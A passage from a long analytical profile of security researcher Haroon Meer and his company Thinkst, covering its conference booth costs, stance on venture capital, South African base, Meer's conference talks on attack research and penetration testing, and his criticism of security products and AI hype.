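| Shirts, hats, balls and a badge scanner | $2,695 |
| Flights for four people | $10,500 |
| Four hotel rooms for seven nights | $14,600 |
| Total | $49,073 |

Renting a television for three days would have cost over $1,000, so Thinkst bought one for $400 and gave it away afterwards. The organisers wanted at least $1,400 for an internet connection, so the company used a phone with a $70 prepaid card instead.

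Over the three days the four of them gave more than 100 demonstrations, and several visitors placed orders on the spot. Meer does not say how many, but seven new customers at $7,500 each would have covered the bill, before the cost of the devices. He was surprised by how much existing customers helped. They came by to say hello and then recommended Canary to strangers, although their employers would seldom have let Thinkst put their logos on its website. By 2024 Thinkst was taking booths at about five shows a year, and everyone in the company took turns working at them. Staff still scanned a visitor's badge only if the visitor asked to be contacted.

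### What Thinkst gave up

Meer says he is not against venture capital, and in the 2021 post he listed what Thinkst had missed by doing without it, including press coverage. He pitched Canary to a number of publications in 2015 but got almost no international coverage beyond an article in *Ars Technica*. Competitors with funding seemed to get coverage easily. When he looked into it, a journalist told him that funding was a positive signal.

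Investors also give a company credibility, or as Meer put it, "permission to act grown up". He wondered whether someone building software with four friends is really a CEO, and thought nobody would ask that after a $15 million investment. Good investors can advise a founder, though he considers them rare. The best-known investors also introduce founders to each other, which probably helps when they sell their companies. In his 2018 post about the booth, he wrote that going from full-time hacking to running a company was sometimes lonely, and that even twenty minutes with another founder helped.

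The lack of press worried Meer least, because customers came anyway and the funded competitors he had in mind no longer existed by 2021. In the comments, a reader who had worked with more than 100 start-ups during their investment rounds made a better case for investors, writing that outside criticism can make inexperienced founders reconsider their product and even their ethics. Thinkst may have needed this less than most, since Meer had helped run SensePost for years.

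Thinkst objects to venture capital because of what it does to products. In *Rhyming years and changing gears*, the abstract of a keynote at South Africa's Python conference, Slaviero argues that most modern start-ups are built to be sold within three to five years, and that this affects virtually every decision about the product. Thinkst's *RSAC, Infosec-themes, and crummy products* (2026) describes this pattern in security. A new area becomes fashionable and attracts investment. Analysts ask the established companies what they are doing about it, and one of those companies buys the start-up with the most visible funding and the biggest booth. The investors and founders get their money, and the buyer's share price rises. About 16 months later, the founders have left, the buyer has dismissed much of the team, and customers have nothing better than before.

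The post names no companies, so it makes an argument about incentives but doesn't show how often this happens. It is also harsher than Meer was in 2018. The security researcher Dave Aitel had said that the RSA show was worthwhile only for people selling their company, not their product, and Meer called this "not quite true" because his own booth had sold Canaries. The 2026 post says Aitel was mostly right. Thinkst published it two months after buying DeceptIQ. Thinkst had no share price for that deal to raise, but it is too early to judge the deal by the post's own measure, which is whether customers benefit.

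### Product, reputation and luck

Meer wanted young companies to take one lesson from the 2021 post, that "the product absolutely matters". But he warned in a footnote that even with hindsight it was hard to know which moments had been important. Thinkst's *(Other) lessons for security product founders (from the Wright brothers)* (2026) acknowledges that advice such as "just focus on the product" glosses over the early team, hard work and sometimes luck. Meer had told Askins that Thinkst was "a little bit lucky" to be in a terrible industry, where customers were used to buying products they could not get working.

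He also had a reputation that most founders lack. A reader of the 2021 post suggested that people in the industry were willing to try Canary because they knew Meer would not sell them something useless. Thinkst agreed that this was a fair point, and suggested that founders without a name in their field find people who have one and show them the product.

Reputation cannot be the whole explanation, because Thinkst had the same founder and much the same reputation when it sold ThinkstScapes and Phish5, and neither grew into a business like Canary. Ease of use also seems to have mattered a lot. Thinkst's own OpenCanary is free, and Meer wrote that it was probably the competitor the company met most often, though still not very often. Customers who paid $7,500 anyway were presumably paying for convenience and support. But none of this shows that an unknown company could have sold the same device,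 and Meer's account has no comparison that would test this.

### Staying in South Africa

In the comments on the 2021 post, Thinkst said that it had largely ignored South African customers, who were still a very small part of the total. It gave the same reason that readers had complained about, that local companies and research institutions automatically buy imported technology. Meer told Saba that he had never moved the company overseas partly because he wanted it to be an example of a South African software company that serves the world, a reason he called "a little bit flighty". By March 2021, Thinkst had given over a million dollars to local charities in two years, and in 2020 it paid for three students' tuition and accommodation.

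Meer partly blames universities for the shortage of such companies. He told Fin24 in 2017 that South Africans were becoming "users of things that the rest of the world builds" when they should be building things for the rest of the world. He said that elderly professors were teaching material that had been barely relevant 15 years earlier, and that nobody should get a computer science degree without having built something real. In 2021 he asked Saba why Harvard and Stanford had produced the founders of Facebook and Google while equally clever South African students hoped for a job installing other people's software.

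Harvard and Stanford are weak evidence about teaching, because Mark Zuckerberg left Harvard without finishing his degree and Meer says he learned mostly from his own job in his university's computer department. Meer's other explanation fits these cases better. He told Saba that a Harvard student knows Zuckerberg recently sat in the same lecture hall, whereas a South African student has few such examples to copy.

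Hussein Suleman, a computer science professor at the University of Cape Town (UCT), wants much the same result as Meer but has a different view of what a degree is for. *We need to realign computer science with societal needs* (UCT News, 2020) reports that "tool builders" was one of the themes of his inaugural lecture. According to WeThinkCode's *Why SA's Tech Talent Pipeline is Failing to Deliver Outcomes*, he argues that computer science is not the same as programming, and that universities exist to produce people who build tools, not just use them. WeThinkCode, a coding school that competes with universities for students, replies that South African employers are desperate for people who can use the tools and deliver working code.

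Another common explanation is that South Africa lacks the resources. When Saba raised it, Meer said that this was "not true", because South African students use the same MacBooks and Amazon cloud services as everyone else. He had conceded to Fin24 that nobody in South Africa could have started Google, because its founders began by downloading the web to their university's computers at a time when South Africans struggled to download pictures. Data was still expensive in 2017, and he feared that the country might never catch up if its infrastructure kept lagging. But he said that companies such as Netflix and Snapchat had rented their computers from cloud providers, and that a South African with a credit card could do the same at a price he did not think prohibitive.

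A new company has to pay its staff until customers arrive, even if cheap cloud computing means it doesn't need to build a data centre. Thinkst already had consulting clients and a well-known founder when it began work on Canary, advantages that a student with a laptop and a cloud account lacks.

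## Conference talks: from attack research to criticism of the security industry

Meer was well known before Canary existed, largely because of his conference talks. Thinkst publishes a list of 37 talks from 2002 to 2019. It names no speakers, but it begins eight years before the company did, so it is essentially Meer's own record. It leaves out his talks at DEF CON, a hacker conference that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas each summer. It also omits his 2016 keynote at 44CON, a London security conference. These are the main talks, with details from the conferences' own records where they exist:

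| Year | Talk | Event | Keynote | Co-speaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | Setiri | Black Hat USA, DEF CON, Black Hat Asia | No | Roelof Temmingh (DEF CON), Jaco van Graan (Asia) |
| 2007 | It's All About the Timing | Black Hat USA, DEF CON | No | Marco Slaviero |
| 2008 | Pushing the Camel through the Eye of the Needle | Black Hat USA | No | Marco Slaviero |
| 2009 | Clobbering the Cloud | Black Hat USA | No | Nick Arvanitis, Marco Slaviero |
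| 2011 | Penetration Testing Considered Harmful Today | 44CON | No | None listed |
| 2012 | You & Your Research | Troopers | Yes | None listed |
| 2013 | A talk about (info-sec) talks | 44CON | No | None listed |
| 2015 | Bring Back the Honeypots | Black Hat USA | No | Marco Slaviero |
| 2015 | What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There | Black Hat Europe | Yes | None listed |
| 2016 | Light at the end of the tunnel | 44CON | Yes | None listed |
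| 2019 | The security products we deserve | Virus Bulletin | Yes | Adrian Sanabria |
| 2025 | Security Products Don't Have To Suck | Ringzer0, Austin | Yes | None listed |

The introduction to *haroon meer reveals his process for security research*, an interview from about 2011, says he had presented at almost every Las Vegas Black Hat since 2002. That was fair at the time, since Thinkst's list has him there every year from 2002 to 2010 except 2003 and 2005. In SensePost's *Viva Las Vegas!* (2007), Meer wrote that "we" were about to present there for the sixth year running, but he presumably meant the company. He presented much less often after 2010. The list has Black Hat talks in 2015 and 2017, and he spoke there again in 2024.

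The records above list 12 talks by Meer at Black Hat conferences, including those in Asia and Europe, and two at DEF CON. Some DEF CON talks may be missing, but even if he had repeated every Las Vegas Black Hat talk at DEF CON, the total would be 22. The claim that he has spoken at Black Hat and DEF CON "dozens of times" is therefore an exaggeration.

### Research talks at SensePost

In 2002 Meer spoke about Setiri, a demonstration trojan he had written with Temmingh and van der Walt. It sent data out of a network through a copy of Internet Explorer running in an invisible window. People had set their personal firewalls to let Explorer reach the web, so the firewalls let Setiri through too. Temmingh and Meer presented it at DEF CON (*Setiri*), and Black Hat's Asian programme that October listed Meer and van Graan with the same subject (Black Hat, 2002).

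AQBARROS (2002), in *RES*, a post to a mailing list on intrusion detection, remarked that people had for years used trojans that hide their messages in web traffic, but had started discussing them widely only after SensePost's Black Hat talk. Two years later, Meer (2004) wrote in *Setiri + Invisible browsers != browsers* that "very little has been done to combat the problem" and released a few lines of code to help firewalls treat invisible browsers differently from visible ones. He was therefore publishing defences, at least occasionally, six years before he founded Thinkst.

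The 2007 talk was about timing attacks, which extract information from how long a system takes to respond. Cryptographers had long used them to recover secret keys. In *It's all about the timing*, Meer and Slaviero (2007) examined the use of these attacks against ordinary web applications. They described a well-protected server on which an analyst could run commands but could not see the results, because the application did not display them and a firewall blocked all outgoing connections. The analyst could still get information out by making the server pause before it answered and encoding the information in the length of the pause. The first version used a different length for each letter and took eight minutes to send a five-letter word. The second sent the word in binary, pausing only for ones, and took 50 seconds.

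Meer and Slaviero then applied the method to databases, where it was slower than existing ways of extracting data but worked in more places. They also examined how a malicious website could use a visitor's browser to time other sites' responses, and so learn information that browsers are supposed to keep from it. They credited earlier researchers with much of the theory, and mainly contributed working tools and evidence that the attacks were practical. The abstract of *It's All About the Timing* (InfoconDB, 2007) describes timing attacks as fairly common in web applications "if only we were looking for them".

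"Clobbering the Cloud" covered cloud services in 2009. In the interview two years later, Meer said the cloud worried him mainly because many services required users to give up a lot of privacy for convenience. He did not expect the companies to fix this, since they had designed the services that way.

By then he had doubts about his own kind of research. In a talk at 44CON in 2011, he said SensePost had spent years finding increasingly clever ways to move data through a compromised database, which "all made us feel very clever". He compared this to being sent to drain a swamp and becoming so good at fighting the alligators that you forget about the swamp.

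### The case against penetration testing

The swamp was part of the talk "Penetration Testing Considered Harmful Today". The heading on Thinkst's annotated slides dates the talk to 2010, but 44CON dates it to 2011, as Meer did when Thinkst put the slides online in March 2012. His thesis, as he summarized it then, was that penetration testing had become a necessary part of securing a network, with a multi-million-dollar industry behind it, "despite the clear signs that it is not helping all that much".

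His main evidence was an informal poll. He asked friends in the industry how many good zero-days they would need to get from outside a company to its most valuable data. He had guessed three, but almost everyone said one, even for companies that had paid for security tests for years. These were only opinions, but they came from people who broke into networks for a living.

Meer then argued that real attackers had zero-days. In Operation Aurora, made public in 2010, attackers used one to break into about 38 companies, including Google. HBGary's leaked emails showed people offering zero-days for sale, and Meer put the price of one at roughly $5,000 to $10,000. Testers without zero-days said they always got in anyway. Meer replied that a client needed to know how anyone could get in, not just how one team had. Testers with zero-days could use only the ones they had, and Dave Aitel estimated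 that developing another took about 450 hours, too long for most engagements. As a result, test reports seldom mentioned web browsers, which Meer considered the weakest software on most machines.

Meer used the economic idea of a "market for lemons" to explain why clients kept buying penetration tests. Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so the owners of good cars stop selling. Meer thought buyers of penetration tests also could not tell good testers from bad ones. Tests were also easy to sell because they always produced a result.

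He wanted to keep testing, but proposed that the client and the testers first decide what kind of attacker the client faced and how many zero-days that attacker could afford. The testers would get a card for each zero-day. They could play a card to take control of a chosen machine without breaking into it, then continue from there. They could still find forgotten passwords by chance, but the result would depend less on which tools they happened to have.

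Testers had made similar complaints before him. In October 2010, two experienced testers, David Kennedy and Eric Smith, gave a talk about the state of their trade. Kennedy (2010) described the talk on his company's blog in *Traditional Penetration Testing is DEAD*.

The best defence of penetration testing came from Meer's old firm, SensePost. In *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012), a colleague with almost 13 years in security testing wrote that breaking in was only one phase of a proper assessment, and that hardly anyone sold it as a cure. Cholesterol tests don't prevent heart attacks either, but they show a patient whether to change something and, later, whether the change worked. He liked the cards and wanted to try them, but asked why only zero-days should have one, when a client could just as well face a malicious administrator or a break-in at a supplier. He preferred threat modelling,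 in which client and tester list everything that could go wrong, rank the risks and test the most important ones.

This answers part of the talk, because a test within a wider programme is more useful than the stand-alone purchase Meer was attacking. He had already accepted that a well-defended client might reasonably buy a penetration test. The reply also admits that the process around testing was not having the desired effect. It does not deal with the lemons problem, since a client who cannot judge a penetration test will struggle to judge a threat model too. *Dead or Alive*, by the security research firm Securosis, defends penetration testing more simply, saying that it gives insights "you can't get any other way". Meer partly agreed, so his proposal kept human testers on real networks.

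### Researchers and their conferences

Meer next turned his attention to security researchers. The Troopers conference in Germany lists a 2012 keynote by Meer called "You & Your Research", and he made a similar argument in a keynote at Hack in the Box in Kuala Lumpur that October. *'Security research is a serious business'* (Yapp, 2012) reports that he repeated the mathematician Richard Hamming's question to scientists about what the great problems in their field were and whether they were working on them. His own example was web authentication, which he called fundamentally broken.

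Meer thought that talented people chose small problems because these brought headlines and conference talks, while a big one might need ten years "locked in a room". He thought most projects became boring after a good start, and people gave up before the worthwhile part. He accepted that there was nothing wrong with small problems as such, but suggested paying less attention to research that made news without advancing the field. However, nobody can reliably tell in advance which small results will matter, and somebody still has to find and fix small flaws.

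His 2013 talk at 44CON, "A talk about (info-sec) talks", probably grew out of the conference database that Thinkst had built. He had said in the interview that he hoped the data would show how topics changed over the years and how many talks were new rather than repeats. At Black Hat Europe in 2015, he listed conferences among the industry's distractions. He quoted the researcher Jacob Torrey's warning that security specialists' contributions were becoming less and less relevant to most people on the internet.

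Meer's career is decent evidence against his own complaint. The Setiri talk drew attention to a neglected problem, and conferences brought clients to SensePost and gave Thinkst the raw material for ThinkstScapes. But two years of attention to Setiri had led to very little defence, which supports his complaint.

### "What Got Us Here Won't Get Us There"

Black Hat (2015) announced Meer as the keynote speaker for its Amsterdam conference on 12 November 2015, and later confirmed that he gave the talk. He adapted the talk's title from a business book by Marshall Goldsmith about successful people whose old habits hold them back. He wanted to explain why the security industry, with bigger budgets and teams than ever, was still struggling with problems it had known about since the 1990s.

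Meer began his slides with the possibility that there was no crisis. He quoted a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, which argued that online security was far better than media accounts and industry reports suggested. He countered with what he called a litmus test, asking whether a company could stop a determined attacker from compromising the computer of its most valuable person, and whether it would know if this happened.

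Most companies would fail, but that does not refute the paper, because a company that is easy to break into can go unharmed for years if few attackers try. Meer had addressed this in 2011, borrowing a point from the security expert Dan Geer, who argued that a long period without disaster makes a disaster more surprising but no less likely.

Meer then argued that things would get worse because software was becoming more complex, and any of its many parts could let an attacker in. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had about 10,000 lines of code in 1991 and had grown enormously since. He also pointed to a flaw in how Java programs read stored data. Researchers had presented it early in 2015, and by November it had turned up in several widely used server products.

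He concluded that security teams had to stop doing some things before they could try others. He counted penetration testing and threat intelligence, the collection and sharing of information about attackers, among the industry's wrong turns. The slides quoted an advocate of threat intelligence, who argued that the best attackers are practically invisible until somebody writes about them, so defenders need better visibility and help deciding which threats matter. Meer responded with the example of the US Office of Personnel Management, which lost millions of government employees' records. An administrator in Argentina and a colleague in China had full access to every database on one of its projects. He suggested that organisations could start with lessons that were six years old before learning about attacks in near real time.

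His point about priorities is sound, although the advocate's wish to see intruders inside the network is also the main reason to buy a Canary. The rest of the talk was about what to do instead. Meer criticised security people for throwing out useful defences because they were imperfect and for enjoying being the antisocial expert who says no. His example of rethinking old assumptions was Google's BeyondCorp, which does not trust a computer just because it is on the office network. He invited attackers to try defence, where he saw "a bunch of interesting hacks waiting to be pulled off". He admitted it was hard to turn a script into a finished product, or to go from being a consultant who is always right to being a vendor. According to Black Hat's programme, he later joined the conference's founder, Jeff Moss, and two others on the closing panel.

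Meer's 2016 keynote at 44CON was subtitled "Hope for team Defence". He explained his reasons for hope more fully in an argument over his next major keynote, which was about products.

### The products we deserve

Meer and Adrian Sanabria closed the Virus Bulletin conference on 4 October 2019 with the keynote "The security products we deserve". Grooten (2019), in *Haroon Meer and Adrian Sanabria to deliver VB2019 closing keynote*, introduced Sanabria as a recent recruit to Thinkst. In the talk's abstract, Meer and Sanabria observed that everybody complained about snake oil and asked why there was so much of it.

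In *The Products We Deserve*, Sanabria and Meer (2019) began with the size of the security industry, counting 2,083 security conferences in 2019, 19 of them running on 4 June. The count was generous, as the 19 included an automotive exhibition and a transport association's annual meeting. They argued that despite all this activity, companies were no better at noticing intruders. Mandiant's 2015 report had put the median time to discovery at 205 days, and in 2019 IBM and the Ponemon Institute put the average time to identify a breach at 206 days.

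The comparison is between a median and an average from different breaches, and Mandiant's median fell from 205 days to 146 a year later. The industry was doing badly in 2019, but these numbers do not show that it had made no progress.

Sanabria and Meer gave three causes. First, companies raised money from investors who wanted a quick sale and preferred a complicated pitch to a useful one. In their example, Stanford postgraduates promised to crawl the dark web with machine learning, while a system administrator only wanted to get rid of shared administrator passwords. Second, companies built products badly, adding complexity that made the products insecure, and most buyers could not tell. Third, companies sold their products badly, through gimmicks, awards and analysts who both advised and rated companies. One guide that Sanabria and Meer quoted recommended placing advertisements in an analyst's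 home airport and finding out what the analyst liked to drink in the morning.

To test the industry's awards, they invented a security company and a founder called Paul. The company won awards and Paul received three job offers, as Metacast's *Security Snake Oil & the Products We Deserve* (2020) also recounts in its notes to an interview with Meer. They then found that 14 award websites shared one Google Analytics account, which suggests that the same people ran them. This is the strongest evidence in the talk, because anyone could check it. But they also cited a survey of 108 people in which such awards played no part in 82% of purchasing decisions, so fake awards may be embarrassing but explain little about which products succeed.

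The talk ended hopefully, with Sanabria and Meer telling buyers to demand more and start-ups to change. Thomas Dullien, a researcher also known as Halvar Flake, made a more serious challenge to that ending. In 2022 he wrote on the Dailydave mailing list that most security products have no clear economic payoff, so their success depends mainly on the sales team and only secondarily on whether they measurably work. He advised technical founders who were bad at building sales teams to avoid the field. Meer (2022) replied in *Re* that this was changing and that a company could increasingly win by concentrating on its product and customers. He cited Thinkst's own growth as proof.

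One success shows that it can be done, but not that it is becoming easier. The talk's own premise that buyers cannot judge quality supports Dullien's view, since buyers can hardly reward quality they cannot see. Canary largely avoids this problem because customers see it work when their penetration testers set it off, but makers of products that fail silently lack this advantage.

### A critic with a product to sell

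Meer's criticism of other companies' products is also good marketing for his own. "The Products We Deserve" presented Canary's page of customer praise as a sign of hope, and Thinkst sponsored many of the *Risky Business* episodes in which he comments on the industry.

His main complaints are older than Canary, though. He argued in 2011 that clients were wasting money on tests, four years before he had a honeypot to sell, and SensePost had made its money from those tests while he worked there. He is therefore unlikely to have invented the criticism to promote Canary, although he still had a commercial interest because Thinkst was already selling consulting and research. The evidence about awards also stands regardless of who gathered it. His interest matters most when he uses Thinkst as evidence, as in his reply to Dullien.

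In November 2025 Meer argued that a vendor who asks customers to put a device on their networks must explain how it keeps that device safe, according to the episode notes in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of haroon meer*. Thinkst publishes such an explanation for its own product, Canary. The notes contrast this with the "trust me, bro" approach of Palo Alto and Fortinet, two much larger makers of security equipment.

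### Promises about AI

Meer was still criticizing security products in March 2025, when he opened the Ringzer0 conference in Austin with *Security products don't have to suck*. He recalled a quip the researcher known as FX had made some 15 years earlier, that judging by quality, a network would be safer behind Microsoft Word than behind a Check Point firewall. Meer thought security products were still "pretty terrible", in both ease of use and the number of flaws in them. He also repeated his attack on industry awards.

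Two months later he was on *Risky Business* talking about the AI hype at that year's RSA Conference. Hype was familiar at the conference, but hype about AI was fairly new. CERIAS (2023), a security research centre at Purdue University, had reported from the 2023 conference that excitement about large language models had apparently not yet begun. Its correspondent was otherwise as critical as Meer, writing that most people he talked to knew little about the fundamentals of the field, and that earlier fads such as blockchain and threat intelligence had passed.

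In March 2026 Thinkst published a post on why the RSA show floor was full of promises that companies could not keep. The post has no byline, but Meer almost certainly wrote it. A newsletter by the grugq (2026), a security researcher, reproduces a message from 27 March in which Meer introduces the post as "a quick thought on RSAC (while flying home)", and the writer of the post is also on the way home from the show.

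He was struck that companies whose products did solve some problems were now advertising solutions to problems nobody could solve yet. His example was "secure AI". He wrote that very few people could deliver secure AI systems, because "we barely know what this means" or how AI will develop inside large companies.

Other visitors to the same conference were more willing to make forecasts. *Where do we go from here?* (2026), a discussion from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that many experts at the conference expected attackers' use of AI to worsen security for 18 to 24 months before defenders caught up. That forecast concerns AI as a tool for attack and defence, so Meer could accept it and still doubt the vendors. Thinkst released its own decoy for AI agents three months after the post, but promised only an alert when an agent fell for it.
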